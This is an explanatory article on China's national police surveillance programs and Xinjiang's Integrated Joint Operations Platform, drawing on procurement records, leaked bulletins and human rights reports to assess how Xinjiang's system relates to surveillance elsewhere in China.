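# Xinjiang's police surveillance and China's national programs: Golden Shield, Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the Police Cloud

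## What are Golden Shield, Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the Police Cloud?

Golden Shield, Skynet, Sharp Eyes and the Police Cloud are national programs through which China's police, since about 2000, have linked their databases, put up cameras and pooled data about people. In Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to some 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, the regional police used similar tools to watch a whole population and to select people for detention. Xinjiang is often described as an extreme case of the national system, and also as a testbed where the authorities tried tools before using them elsewhere. Judging either claim requires knowing what the national system consists of, and it is much less unified than the programs' names suggest.

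### Who runs Chinese policing

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, sets policy and technical standards. Provinces, cities and counties have their own police authorities, the public security bureaus (PSBs), which Haver, in *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, calls "relatively autonomous" although they answer to the ministry. The Communist Party stands over both. According to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, the ministry reports to the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which also oversees prosecutors and courts, and local commissions supervise local bureaus in the same way. (ChinaFile is an online magazine of the Asia Society, an American non-profit.)

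According to ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, local governments largely pay for and build surveillance systems, following campaigns that Beijing announces but only partly funds. A name like Skynet is therefore best understood as both an instruction from Beijing and a label for what many local offices bought in response.

### Golden Shield and intelligence-led policing

In the 1980s and 1990s, China's criminal investigators, economic-crime squads, counter-terrorism officers and political police each had a small intelligence office and treated its information as their own property, according to *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017). If a department couldn't use something, it discarded it or kept it from rivals. The state's older way of monitoring people was also becoming less effective. Under Mao, most urban workers belonged to a *danwei*, a work unit that housed them and kept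 files on them. After the market reforms, people changed jobs and moved around the country, and work units could no longer keep track of them. According to *Intelligence and Informatization* (Schwarck, 2018), the Ministry of Public Security wanted to recover "information dominance" over a society that had become mobile and good with computers.

Golden Shield was the first of these programs. The MPS wanted a data network across the whole police force, platforms to consolidate the information and command centers to analyze it, according to a 2019 report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. That report dates the launch to around 2000. Schwarck dates it to 2003, and Mattis (2011), in *China's Adaptive Approach to the Information Counter-Revolution*, to August 2003, when it began as one of the state's national e-government projects. The earlier date probably refers to the ministry's own plans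 and the later one to the formal start.

In the first phase, Haver writes, the ministry built the shared network, a system of log-ins and access rights, and eight national databases. One holds basic information on the population, so that an officer can quickly look up anyone in China. The second phase added intelligence platforms at every level of the police and a national police mapping system. Mattis, citing the police press, reports that the share of local units on the network rose from roughly 40 to 90 percent in the four years to 2011. But localities controlled at least some of the spending, and Mattis warned that they might end up with incompatible software and have to pass data to each other through the ministry's headquarters.

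American companies supplied a good part of the equipment. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, draws on classified blueprints that a whistleblower took out of China. The blueprints show that in 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defense contractor, on Golden Shield's second phase, including predictive policing, which analyzes data to identify threats before anything has happened. According to a leaked ledger, Chinese police spent tens of millions of dollars on products from companies such as IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft to upgrade the system. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it had complied with the law. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that it knowingly sold technology to the police or military for Golden Shield updates. German, Japanese and Korean firms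 also sold to the police, but Kang found that American companies were by far the biggest suppliers.

Mattis describes Golden Shield as the network that connects the ministry to its local forces. People often use the name for the Great Firewall, the filter that blocks foreign websites in China, which Mattis calls a confusion. Kang makes the distinction less clear by describing Golden Shield as a means of censorship as well as policing. The two overlap somewhat, because the police also monitor the internet and the Huadi blueprints provided for databases to track hundreds of thousands of people online. For Xinjiang, what matters is the police's ability to look people up, which is a separate function from blocking web pages.

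In 2003 the ministry also began to adopt intelligence-led policing, because a network alone wouldn't change how police worked. British police had pioneered the method in the 1990s, and forces in many countries, including the United States, have taken it up. Schwarck describes it as a management philosophy. Analysts assess what officers and databases have gathered, commanders use the assessment to decide where to send people and money, and officers on the street bring back new information. In 2004 the country's police chiefs agreed on a plan for integrated intelligence departments, which now exist at every level from the ministry down to the counties; one Chinese analyst put their staff at 28,000 in 2015. The aim was to act before a crime or protest happened, which gives police a reason to collect data on people who haven't done anything.

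Schwarck concluded in 2017 that the reform gives every jurisdiction the same information and the same quality of analysis. He relied heavily on Chinese police journals, whose contributors explain well how the system is supposed to run. His conclusion looks too generous when compared with procurement records from the same years.

### Safe Cities and Skynet

China's camera programs developed separately, starting in 2003, when the MPS launched Safe Cities and began a nationwide push for video surveillance. Project Skynet grew out of it two years later. Officials promised 20 million cameras in 16 provinces and cities, with round-the-clock coverage of major districts, streets, schools and business centers, and part-time coverage of minor streets. In 2012 the MPS launched another campaign, Smart Cities, which added networked sensors. All three programs were urban. According to Human Rights Watch,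 Skynet has since become the general name for installing cameras in Chinese cities, which makes its size hard to determine. The often-quoted totals don't help much. For example, the market research firm IHS Markit counted 176 million cameras in China in 2016, but that included private ones.

Skynet also expanded beyond cameras. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, describes software that a district police bureau in the north-eastern city of Harbin tried to buy under the Skynet label in 2017. One program would combine a target's phone data, rail tickets and hotel stays. Another would reconstruct people's financial dealings from bank transactions, and a third would link people who had used the same hotel, internet cafe or flight. The bureau also wanted a program trained on old terrorism and violence cases that would "classify and make predictions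 about all people".

### The Police Cloud

By then the ministry had a national program for that kind of work. In a 2015 regulation on information sharing, it ordered the construction of Police Clouds, provincial platforms that pool data from the police, other government departments and companies. These would form the basis of a national database. Human Rights Watch's 2017 study *China* draws on tenders from police in Shandong and Jiangsu provinces and the city of Tianjin, where the bureaus bought the systems themselves. Tianjin's system, the most expensive, cost 27 million yuan, about 4 million US dollars.

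The police in Weihai, a city in Shandong, planned to combine 63 types of their own data with 115 types from 43 other departments and industries. They wanted patients' names and illnesses from the health authorities, and the names and complaints of petitioners, people who take a grievance to higher authorities, from the complaints office. Internet companies would supply social media usernames, and delivery firms would supply the sender, recipient and declared contents of parcels. Much of this data includes national identity numbers, which allow the police to link a person's parcels and medical records in one file.

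The police in Jinan, the provincial capital, wanted to use such files to find associates. An officer would start from a person of concern and search for anyone who had travelled with that person twice, or gone to an internet cafe with them more than twice. The system would draw the relationships as a map, and the officer could then examine the data on each associate. An associate need not be suspected of anything, so two colleagues who take the same business trips would presumably match.

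Much of the design centers on "key persons" (Human Rights Watch translates the term as "focus personnel"), people the police list for special monitoring. The MPS has seven categories: petitioners, those who "undermine stability", people involved in terrorism, major criminals, people involved with drugs, wanted persons, and people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances". The second category can include almost anyone, and people have no legal way to find out whether they are listed or to contest it.

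Police can also list a person because of a relative's record. In September 2015, according to a Shandong newspaper that Human Rights Watch cites, a man with a record of drug use checked into a hotel, and a text message alerted the local police. They went to see him, discovered that his sister had been punished for "endangering state security", and put him under key-person monitoring as well.

Kang reports on the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu who have petitioned for years over the seizure of their land. The government receives their train tickets, hotel bookings and phone calls, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to go to Beijing about 20 times in recent years, and men have seized them each time, often before they set off.

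Under Tianjin's tender, its Police Cloud would be able to monitor "people of certain ethnicity", people with "extreme thoughts" and "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang", find their homes and follow their movements on a map. Police in Tianjin, a port on the east coast near Beijing, had made being Uyghur a search criterion in an ordinary municipal system. In Yancheng, in Jiangsu, the police wanted to follow vehicles with Xinjiang registrations.

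It is unclear how much of this worked. Chinese academics reported that other agencies resisted handing over data, that frontline officers collected it carelessly, that records from different programs were incompatible and that few officers could analyze them. Two big-data experts who read the findings before publication doubted that the police had enough data points to follow large numbers of people in real time. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile in 2020 that the group had documented the purchase of equipment but knew much less about "whether or not the integration has happened".

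### Sharp Eyes

Also in 2015, nine Party and state bodies, including the MPS, issued the policy behind Project Sharp Eyes, whose name recalls a saying of Mao's praising people who watch one another. The project extended the cameras to the countryside and aimed to connect existing ones. The policy called for video surveillance to cover 100 percent of "key public spaces" and for every camera network in key areas to be linked by the end of 2020. How much the coverage target required depended largely on which spaces officials counted as key.

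The nine bodies said they needed the campaign because of poor planning, missing standards for networking and "imperfect laws and regulations". The campaign also grew out of a worry about mobility. Officials all over China repeated, in identical words, that people could now "cross jurisdictions to band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally".

Sharp Eyes was also supposed to connect cameras with grassroots workers. Chinese cities had for some years used grid management, dividing each locality into small units and assigning workers to watch the residents, deal with their problems and report to their superiors. A former mayor of Guangzhou estimated that a worker responsible for 200 families would know the basic facts about each family within three months and could count every member within six. The 2015 policy called for gradually linking the video networks to the platforms these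 workers use.

The central government gave Sharp Eyes projects 3.1 billion yuan up to the end of 2017, and its five-year plan projected 10 billion from 250 model cities between 2016 and 2020. ChinaFile found more than 14 billion yuan (2.1 billion US dollars) in contracts that mention the campaign, and believes this is an undercount. The burden on local budgets varied widely. Zhoukou, a city of 11 million in Henan, spent 270 million yuan on surveillance in 2018, nearly as much as its education budget. Beijing's Fengtai district spent 127 million on surveillance and almost 6 billion on education.

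### What the procurement notices show

These totals come from the broadest study of the national programs so far. ChinaFile collected 76,375 procurement notices, which are published purchase requests and contract awards from Chinese government offices, dated June 2004 to May 2020. It included only notices that contained a surveillance keyword and came from a body responsible for watching public spaces or from the offices above it. Some 22,000 named a winning bidder. About 7,000 came with supplements, a few of them hundreds of pages long, and several hundred of the supplements contain long explanations of why officials wanted the equipment.

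The number of notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of all counties in China, bought surveillance equipment. More than 8,500 separate state and Party agencies appear as buyers in the 22,000 awards, with fewer than three contracts each on average. About 65 percent of the agencies were public security bodies, and the rest included local governments, urban management offices and Party commissions.

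China's surveillance system is fragmented. Batke and Ohlberg found no single database with all the country's surveillance data, and they judged that even a sophisticated tracking system may lose someone who crosses a county line. The ministry and its branches alone run separate systems for the general population, fugitives and migrants, in addition to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform that Xinjiang's police use. Officials know about this fragmentation and spend money to address it. In 2019 Beijing was working on a platform to let departments share footage from 200,000 cameras, with capacity for a million. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cautioned ChinaFile against mistaking the gaps for chaos, because there is "also a lot of standardization".

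Notices are much better evidence of what officials want than of what they get. The office that issues a tender may never award the contract, the supplier may have oversold its software, and the finished system may sit unused. The collection also has gaps, and they aren't random. Some provinces post diligently and others don't, officials may delete notices that have become embarrassing, and only 176 of the 76,375 come from Xinjiang. The MPS itself believed that the country's video systems still lacked analytical capability, according to a bidding document cited in The New York Times' *China’s expanding surveillance state* (2022).

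There is still some evidence that surveillance has had results, and county police evidently didn't need a national database to achieve them. Chinese counties acquired digital surveillance at different times, so Xu (2020) compared changes in counties that had it with changes in those that didn't. Surveillance raised both local spending on public security and arrests of political activists.

### The programs in 2025 and 2026

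The newer slogan is "smart policing". *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), from a newsletter by journalists who worked in China, traces it to a push in 2017 to let ordinary officers use data analysis and to get provincial forces to clean up, merge and eventually share their records. Smart policing builds on the older programs. A police handbook from 2018 sets out common formats and interfaces as the groundwork for Sharp Eyes. It also sets out a way to reduce each person's various identifiers to one code, so that officers can quickly find even someone without a national identity number. Screenshots in the handbook, from a system in Hunan province, show how many former convicts, drug users and members of ethnic minorities live in an officer's area, along with hotel check-ins in real time, journeys, phone contacts and bank records. Officers need a log-in and the right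 permissions, but not a court order. NetAskari assumes that capabilities have grown considerably since 2018, but as of December 2025 it still described the merging of records as gradual and unfinished.

A national regulation on public video surveillance followed in 2025, according to *Nationwide Surveillance Infrastructure and Offline Enforcement*, published by the anonymous website CCP Deconstructed. Sales of American equipment slowed sharply from 2019, after sanctions over Xinjiang, and Chinese firms have replaced some of the products. But Kang found that contracts to maintain IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft systems were still widespread in 2025.

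Kondi (2026) reports in *Hardwired Repression* that more of the work now depends on data centers, and that their construction in the western regions has sped up since Beijing launched a plan in 2022 to process the east's data there. Kondi also repeats an estimate that China has 700 million facial recognition cameras, or about one for every two people. Kang's analysts give the same ratio for cameras of every kind, so it is doubtful that all 700 million have facial recognition. When Chongxin county in Gansu province ordered nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for the local temple.

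## How does the Xinjiang police system work, and how is it tied to the national programs?

While other provinces were buying Police Clouds, Xinjiang's police built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). It collects records about the region's residents and flags people who match certain rules for officials to investigate. The Xinjiang PSB has published procurement notices for it since August 2016, the month Chen Quanguo became the region's Party secretary and began to intensify a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. Kashgar, a prefecture in the south, was apparently one of the first places to use the system regularly. Officials sent many of the people it flagged to "political education" camps, which the government calls vocational training centers. By 2019 the camps held up to a million people, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible.

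### The records and the number that joins them

The platform takes in data from machines and officials. Its cameras, some of which can recognize faces or see in the dark, watch places such as supermarkets, schools and the homes of religious figures. "WiFi sniffers" collect the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints supply ID card and license plate numbers, and gated communities supply visitor records. Human Rights Watch found these sources in procurement notices and described them in February 2018. Official reports also mention health, banking, family planning and legal records.

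*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) reports that the system also collects data from electricity meters, gas stations and parcel deliveries. The parcel records include the recipient's phone number, X-ray images, and photos of the parcel before and after opening. Some checkpoints also have "data doors", gates that secretly read the identifiers of people's phones as they walk through.

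Officials collect the rest of the information by visiting residents at home. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials on these visits, many from offices unrelated to policing. They may come every day or once every two months, depending on how much the authorities trust the family. They enter what they learn into the IJOP's phone app or one of two other apps that reportedly send data to it. In 2017 an Urumqi businessman had to state on a form how many times a day he prayed, which mosque he attended and whether the IJOP had already flagged him. One interviewee said that officials would report a person for owning a lot of books, unless there was a ready explanation such as a teaching job.

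The national ID number links these records, as it does in the Police Clouds, so records of a stop for gas, a checkpoint and a parcel can all end up in one file. Xinjiang's residents have to show their ID cards more often than people elsewhere in China, for example to buy a knife. Because the number is national, it can in principle link Xinjiang's files to police records from anywhere in the country.

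### What the app revealed

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and asked Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer it. The version dates from November 20, 2017. Human Rights Watch had no password and didn't connect to the police servers, so the team recreated the app's screens from its code, without any residents' data. For screens that wouldn't load, the researchers relied on the code alone. A person familiar with the app recognized the screenshots. The app's digital certificate also matched that of another product from Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering Company (HBFEC), then a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor.

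Officials use the app to enter personal data (including height, blood type and political affiliation), report anything suspicious and receive "investigative missions." They also choose from a menu of 36 "person types" singled out for attention. These include unofficial imams and people who have returned from abroad, have more children than the law allows, have given up their smartphones or seldom use their front doors. The app flags 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Telegram, many virtual private networks (VPNs, which can get around website blocks) and iMessage, which Apple installs on every iPhone. Most of the behavior the app covers has no obvious connection with terrorism, and much of it has none with religion.

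Much of the platform seems to run on simple if-then rules. If a phone drops out of the records, a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, or someone leaves the area where they are registered to live, the platform sends an official to find out why. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised.

That conclusion is better supported for the app than for the whole system. The central computers generate the alerts, and the app only delivers them. Human Rights Watch describes the central system as largely a black box. For example, the app shows that officials must investigate unusual electricity use but not how much electricity counts as unusual. Human Rights Watch also couldn't determine whether the central system uses big-data algorithms.

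One leaked document suggests that the platform worked more like a points system than a set of single rules, though neither takes advanced computing. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) is part of the China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019. In it, regional officials told the prefectures that the platform attached tags to people, that one person could have several, and that the tags carried different weights. Officials were to choose measures according to the weights, and to treat people more harshly if they belonged to a group whose members had many tags.

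### A driver who doesn't own the car

Since July 2016, gas stations in Xinjiang have been introducing equipment that reads the license plate at the entrance, and drivers have to swipe an ID card before filling up. The platform uses the plate and ID number to check whether the driver is the car's registered owner. If a woman buys gas while borrowing her brother's car, for example, the platform finds a mismatch.

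An alert about a "mismatch between the person and the vehicle" then goes to an official's phone, along with the time and frequency of the gas station visits. The official has to investigate, choose an explanation from a menu (the driver borrowed, bought or sold, rented or hired the car, or "other"), and decide whether the matter is suspicious and needs further investigation. If the official accepts that the woman borrowed the car, the case presumably ends there, although the platform may well keep a record of it.

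When a car that is second-hand or belongs to someone on a watch list passes a checkpoint, the app prompts officials to record the driver's ID and phone numbers, search the car for forbidden items and check phones for VPNs, unusual software and suspicious websites. They also record who else is in the car, so passengers can end up in police files because of an ordinary errand.

The rules for phones work in a similar way. Aylin, a student abroad whom Human Rights Watch interviewed under a pseudonym, said that an official had called her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. Her mother said 11 years. The official accused her of lying and said it was seven, and she hung up in fright. She then got a new SIM card with her son's ID. Two days later the authorities detained both mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

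### What happens to people the platform flags

The platform sends names to police and local officials, who decide whether to detain someone. They are supposed to act the same day, and they weigh the platform's data together with other information, such as how a person behaves at political study meetings. Outcomes range from a few questions to prison, and include bans on leaving the area or entering public places. Alim, a former detainee, moved around freely for a week after his release, until an alarm went off as he entered a mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he had better stay at home.

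The bulletin from June 2017 shows roughly how often a flag led to detention. Between June 19 and 25, the platform sent local governments in southern Xinjiang's four prefectures the names of 24,412 suspicious people. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", placed 706 in criminal detention, put 2,096 under preventive surveillance, and were "temporarily unable" to detain another 5,508. The four groups add up to 419 fewer than the total, and some of the figures for individual prefectures don't add up either, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. Still, roughly two-thirds of the people flagged were detained, and only about 4 percent of those detained went through the criminal process. The phrase "temporarily unable" also suggests that officials expected flagged people to be detained.

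Another bulletin, the same command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), shows how the platform narrowed down a large group. The platform identified 1,869,310 Uyghurs, about one in six in the region, who had used the phone file-sharing app Zapya since July 2016. It compared them with its other lists, such as unauthorized imams, people who had stayed abroad for a long time and people connected with either, and singled out 40,557. Local officials had to check them one by one and report within three days. Anyone they couldn't clear of suspicion was to go into "concentrated training". *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), from the same command, gives the result of a cruder search, which found 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account with the same ID card at least three times.

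Unlike the bulletins, which give totals, the Aksu List records why the IJOP picked out each person, usually in a sentence or two. It is a spreadsheet of over 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture, with detention dates from mid-2016 to late 2018. An anonymous source in Xinjiang leaked it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018, and Human Rights Watch published an analysis of it in December 2020. The entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T cites "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list gives their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch called the number, Ms. T's sister answered.

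That call is one of the better reasons to trust the list. Uyghurs abroad also recognized 18 close relatives on it, and the same source had sent recordings with coordinates inside a known camp. The officials who made the list cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent of the detainees, but didn't accuse any of them of committing or planning violence. About four in five of that 10 percent were detained because of a relative or someone else's downloads. Other detainees had repeatedly switched off their phones, used a phone number registered to someone else or traveled to Beijing without permission, and one man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s.

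The Aksu List contains only detainees, so it can't show how many people the platform flagged but officials left alone. The platform also did not select everyone who ended up in a camp. An official who worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local areas had arrest quotas, and that officials met them by arresting people "randomly", including drunkards and people who were lazy. Later the same officials grew tired and stopped checking properly. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they filled in the form and left. The 2017 bulletin contains a similar complaint from regional leaders, who thought local officials were neglecting their checks. The results of the visits prompted by the software therefore depended a good deal on quotas and on how tired the officials were.

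### The ties to the national system

Human Rights Watch judged that Xinjiang's systems share their basic design with those that police were planning and building throughout China. Like a Police Cloud, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) pools data from many agencies and gives priority to listed categories of people. Similar designs do not show that the systems are connected, and in 2018 Human Rights Watch said it was unclear how the IJOP and the Police Cloud were related.

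The IJOP's builder is a more concrete tie to the national programs. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the military contractor that owned HBFEC, announced in March 2016 that it had won a government contract for a program to collate data on people's everyday behavior and predict terrorism. One CETC subsidiary supplies the IJOP. Another, the camera maker Hikvision, won a contract in 2017 to provide equipment for it. That year CETC also opened a national laboratory in Urumqi with the Xinjiang police and researchers from the MPS.

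According to a procurement document from January 2020, CETC built a system also called IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia. Many Hui, another Muslim minority, live in the region. The system cost 281 million yuan (43 million US dollars), about ten times as much as Tianjin's Police Cloud. Human Rights Watch calls this preliminary evidence that the IJOP is in use outside Xinjiang, but it doesn't know how the police in Yinchuan use the system. They may not apply the same rules as the police in Xinjiang.

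The IJOP takes its name from "integrated joint operations", a People's Liberation Army doctrine that relies on linking sensors, computers and command posts so that different forces can act together. Human Rights Watch sees the police's use of this doctrine as a sign that policing in Xinjiang follows a military model. The resemblance is plausible, since the IJOP also collects data from many sensors and sends orders to people on the ground. But this tie to the armed forces doesn't show that the platform is part of any MPS program.

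Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, compared surveillance purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The comparison used more than 300,000 government and company procurement records, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. In all four regions, public security bureaus were the main buyers, the three largest telecommunications companies were prominent distributors, and much of the equipment came from manufacturers such as Hikvision and Uniview. Kondi concludes that "the same architecture" underpins China's presence in all four. But companies this large would appear in almost any comparison, and Beijing regards all four regions as politically sensitive, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary provinces. ChinaFile is more useful for those, because it found that other parts of China use the same surveillance schemes as Xinjiang.

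### Does the IJOP exchange data with other provinces?

Nobody outside the system seems to know whether Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is connected to its counterparts elsewhere in China. The best-known clue is a menu in the IJOP app. When the platform loses track of someone, an official has to find out why, and one of the possible answers is that the person "has left Xinjiang". Human Rights Watch reasoned that if the systems were connected, the IJOP would already have had this information and nobody would have needed to investigate.

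This inference is sensible but weak. The menu for missing ID cards also includes criminal detention and political education, and Xinjiang's own authorities ran both. One person interviewed by Human Rights Watch had seen an IJOP screen that listed who was detained or in political education, with dates. So an answer can appear on the menu even if the platform has at least some of the data, perhaps because the records arrive late or are incomplete.

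The June 2017 bulletins are better evidence, but they are mixed on whether the platform could search national data. Bulletin No. 14 required prefectures to report whether each absent person was abroad, elsewhere in China or somewhere in Xinjiang, and required searches in both the place of origin and the destination. Much of this work would seem unnecessary if the platform could look people up across the country. But *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), from the same command, reports that the platform had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, 344 of them in Turkey. People normally apply for visas at Chinese embassies and consulates, so some national data evidently reached Xinjiang, though it may just have been a list sent from Beijing.

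The trips to Beijing and Shanghai in the Aksu List don't show whether Xinjiang's police could automatically track people in other provinces either, because police could have learned of the trips from tickets, from phone records or by asking. In 2017, Xinjiang most likely received some national data but had no general, automatic way of following a person into another province. Its connections to national systems may have improved a great deal since then.

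### Data centers, and whether the IJOP still exists

More recent evidence is mostly about data centers, the buildings and computers that store the data. C4ADS (2026), the Washington research group that published Kondi's work, calls them the least scrutinized part of Xinjiang's surveillance system. For *Hardwired Repression*, published in May 2026, Kondi searched about 420,000 projects that Xinjiang authorities had approved for mentions of data centers. As of March 2026, the Xinjiang subsidiary of China Telecom, a state-owned company, ran at least four data centers, in Urumqi, Aksu, Hami and Korla. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization that runs its own cities, farms and police, owned several others.

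In October 2024 a vocational school in Yanqi county ordered a "smart campus" system for 796,900 yuan (113,000 US dollars). The order included 15 Hikvision face scanners, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances, each able to store 50,000 faces. If a student breaks a curfew, the system sends an alert with a photo. The IJOP works in a similar way on a larger scale, checking sensor data against rules and sending messages to the person in charge. The contract documents also specify Intel processors and graphics cards from Nvidia or AMD, of types that the United States doesn't restrict as advanced AI chips. The US Commerce Department put the Xinjiang PSB on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, in October 2019.

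Kondi argues that the data centers are the foundation of surveillance in Xinjiang. The contracts only partly support this. China Telecom's largest contract with the Corps is for a medical insurance platform, and others cover servers for a statistics bureau and equipment rooms for schools. The company also serves a customer listed as "A Unit", a label that generally stands for a military or intelligence agency. Police data may be stored in those four centers, but none of this evidence shows that it is. Kondi also warns against generalizing from the case studies.

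It's also unclear whether the IJOP still operates under that name. Kondi describes it in the present tense as a platform that centralizes and processes the region's data, but the source is a 2019 explainer. The 2024 and 2025 contracts in the case studies aren't for the IJOP. In the executive summary of *Monitoring the Frontier* (September 2026), Kondi mentions "predictive policing platforms" without naming one. The police may have renamed the IJOP, merged it into something larger or stopped advertising its contracts. They probably haven't given up its functions, since they still buy so much surveillance equipment.

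New documents may become harder to get because a state-secrets regulation specific to Xinjiang took effect on March 1, 2026. According to the advocacy group Human Rights in China, it requires grassroots Party branches to appoint liaison officers for secrecy and orders the use of AI and big data to monitor the flow of information.

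## Does Xinjiang differ from the rest of China in degree or in kind?

Police in Xinjiang buy largely the same equipment as police elsewhere in China, so the region's tools differ only in degree. The way police use them is harder to call a difference of degree, because they treat whole ethnic groups as suspects, and using the wrong software can lead to months of detention. Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang, is a good place to examine both the tools and their use, because ChinaFile found unusually detailed plans for surveillance there.

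### Shawan's cameras and Xiqiao's

Shawan County has just over 200,000 people. Nearly two-thirds are Han, China's majority group, 18 percent are Kazakh and only 5 percent are Uyghur. In 2017 the county attached a 200-page feasibility study for a new surveillance system to a procurement notice. The planners counted 484 cameras in several separate systems and judged that they fell short of the 2015 national policy behind Sharp Eyes. They also complained that shops, housing compounds and even other government offices hadn't installed enough cameras of their own. They proposed 4,791 networked cameras, including 70 with facial recognition, 50 of which were planned for mosques.

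Xiqiao, a town of about 300,000 in the southern province of Guangdong, bought surveillance equipment at least six times between 2006 and 2019. Officials there wanted at least 1,400 cameras, including 300 ordered in 2019 to capture faces. They chose sites for the face cameras by listing people's basic needs, starting with food, clothing, housing and transportation. The cameras would watch restaurants, grocery stores, bus stations, kindergartens and a martial arts gym. A tourist climbing the local mountain would pass about ten of them, including one next to a statue of the Buddhist goddess Guanyin.

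| | Shawan in 2017 | Shawan as proposed | Xiqiao by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 484 | 4,791 | about 1,400 |
| Cameras per 1,000 residents | 2.4 | 24 | 4.7 |
| Face recognition cameras | not given | 70 | 300 |
| Face recognition cameras per 1,000 residents | not given | 0.35 | 1 |

Before its plan, Shawan had about half as many cameras per resident as Xiqiao. The plan called for about five times as many cameras per resident as Xiqiao, but Xiqiao ordered almost three times as many face recognition cameras per resident as Shawan.

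These ratios are rough. Shawan's figure is the number of cameras proposed, while Xiqiao's is the number ordered over 13 years, and some of the oldest may no longer work. Shawan is nearly as large as Connecticut, and the planners wanted checkpoints with cameras every few kilometers along its highways. Xiqiao receives five million tourists a year, and a per-resident ratio leaves them out. Facial recognition software can also use any camera with a sharp enough picture. Neither place is typical. ChinaFile considers Xiqiao advanced for a Chinese town, and Shawan has far fewer Uyghurs than the counties of southern Xinjiang.

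Shawan went ahead with its project. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020), by the anthropologist Darren Byler, traces the contracts that followed. In December 2017 the county police agreed to pay a Shenzhen company 105 million yuan to build the system and 17.7 million a year for ten years to maintain it. Byler concludes that the police bought and used significant parts of what the study described, though the number of cameras they installed is unknown. The construction price was about 525 yuan per resident, while Zhoukou, in Henan, paid about 25 yuan per resident in 2018. The gap is very large, even considering that Shawan's figure is for a large project in a sparsely populated county and Zhoukou's is for a single year's spending in a crowded city.

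The location of the face cameras may matter more than their number. Shawan, in Xinjiang, planned to put five of every seven at mosques. Chongxin county in Gansu also planned to put two of its five at a temple, but that temple attracts tourists.

### What police in other provinces ask for

There is a good case that Xinjiang is only an extreme version of the national system. The region's procurement notices cite Safe Cities, Smart Cities and Sharp Eyes, as notices elsewhere do. Shawan's planners divided the county into "circles, blocks, grids, lines, and spots" so that cameras could cover every way in and out, and planners in Fujian, Jiangxi and Jiangsu also divided their territory by geography. Shawan's authorities wanted a platform to pass footage from private cameras in hotels, schools and shops to the police, as did authorities in Beijing and four provinces. The county police also sought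 portrait and fingerprint equipment from a research institute of the national Ministry of Public Security.

WiFi sniffers are common too. ChinaFile found requests for them in Guangdong, Guangxi, Shaanxi, Gansu, Fujian and Beijing, among other places. Officials in Fujian hoped to link phones to their owners' accounts on services such as WeChat and Taobao, while those in Guangxi and Guangdong also wanted browsing histories. Two counties in Gansu, using identical wording, described a system that would give everyone on camera a daily score. It would add points for behavior such as entering an area for the first time, or going in and not coming out. The scores resemble the weighted tags that officials in Xinjiang described in 2017.

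Police outside Xinjiang also look for Uyghurs. Several notices from Guangxi and Beijing were for facial recognition that could tell whether a person was Uyghur. Officials in Gansu and Chongqing, and the railway police, wanted software to determine people's ethnicity, and one county in Fujian wanted to monitor the places where Uyghurs lived. Tianjin's Police Cloud was designed to make similar searches. In December 2020 the trade publication IPVM reported that the technology companies Megvii and Huawei had worked together on a "Uighur alarm" for video surveillance. So police elsewhere in China also treat an ethnic group as a category of suspect, even if it is one category among many.

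The Harbin police's 2017 request for software that would predict terrorists is further evidence that Xinjiang's methods are not unique. The software they described was more ambitious than the if-then rules in Xinjiang's police app, but it probably wouldn't have worked well. Terrorist attacks are rare, so the program would have had few examples to learn from, and nearly everyone it flagged would have been harmless. ChinaFile also cites a warning from the American Civil Liberties Union that police records are a biased sample of crime because they mainly show what the police have responded to.

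### How ethnicity changes the result

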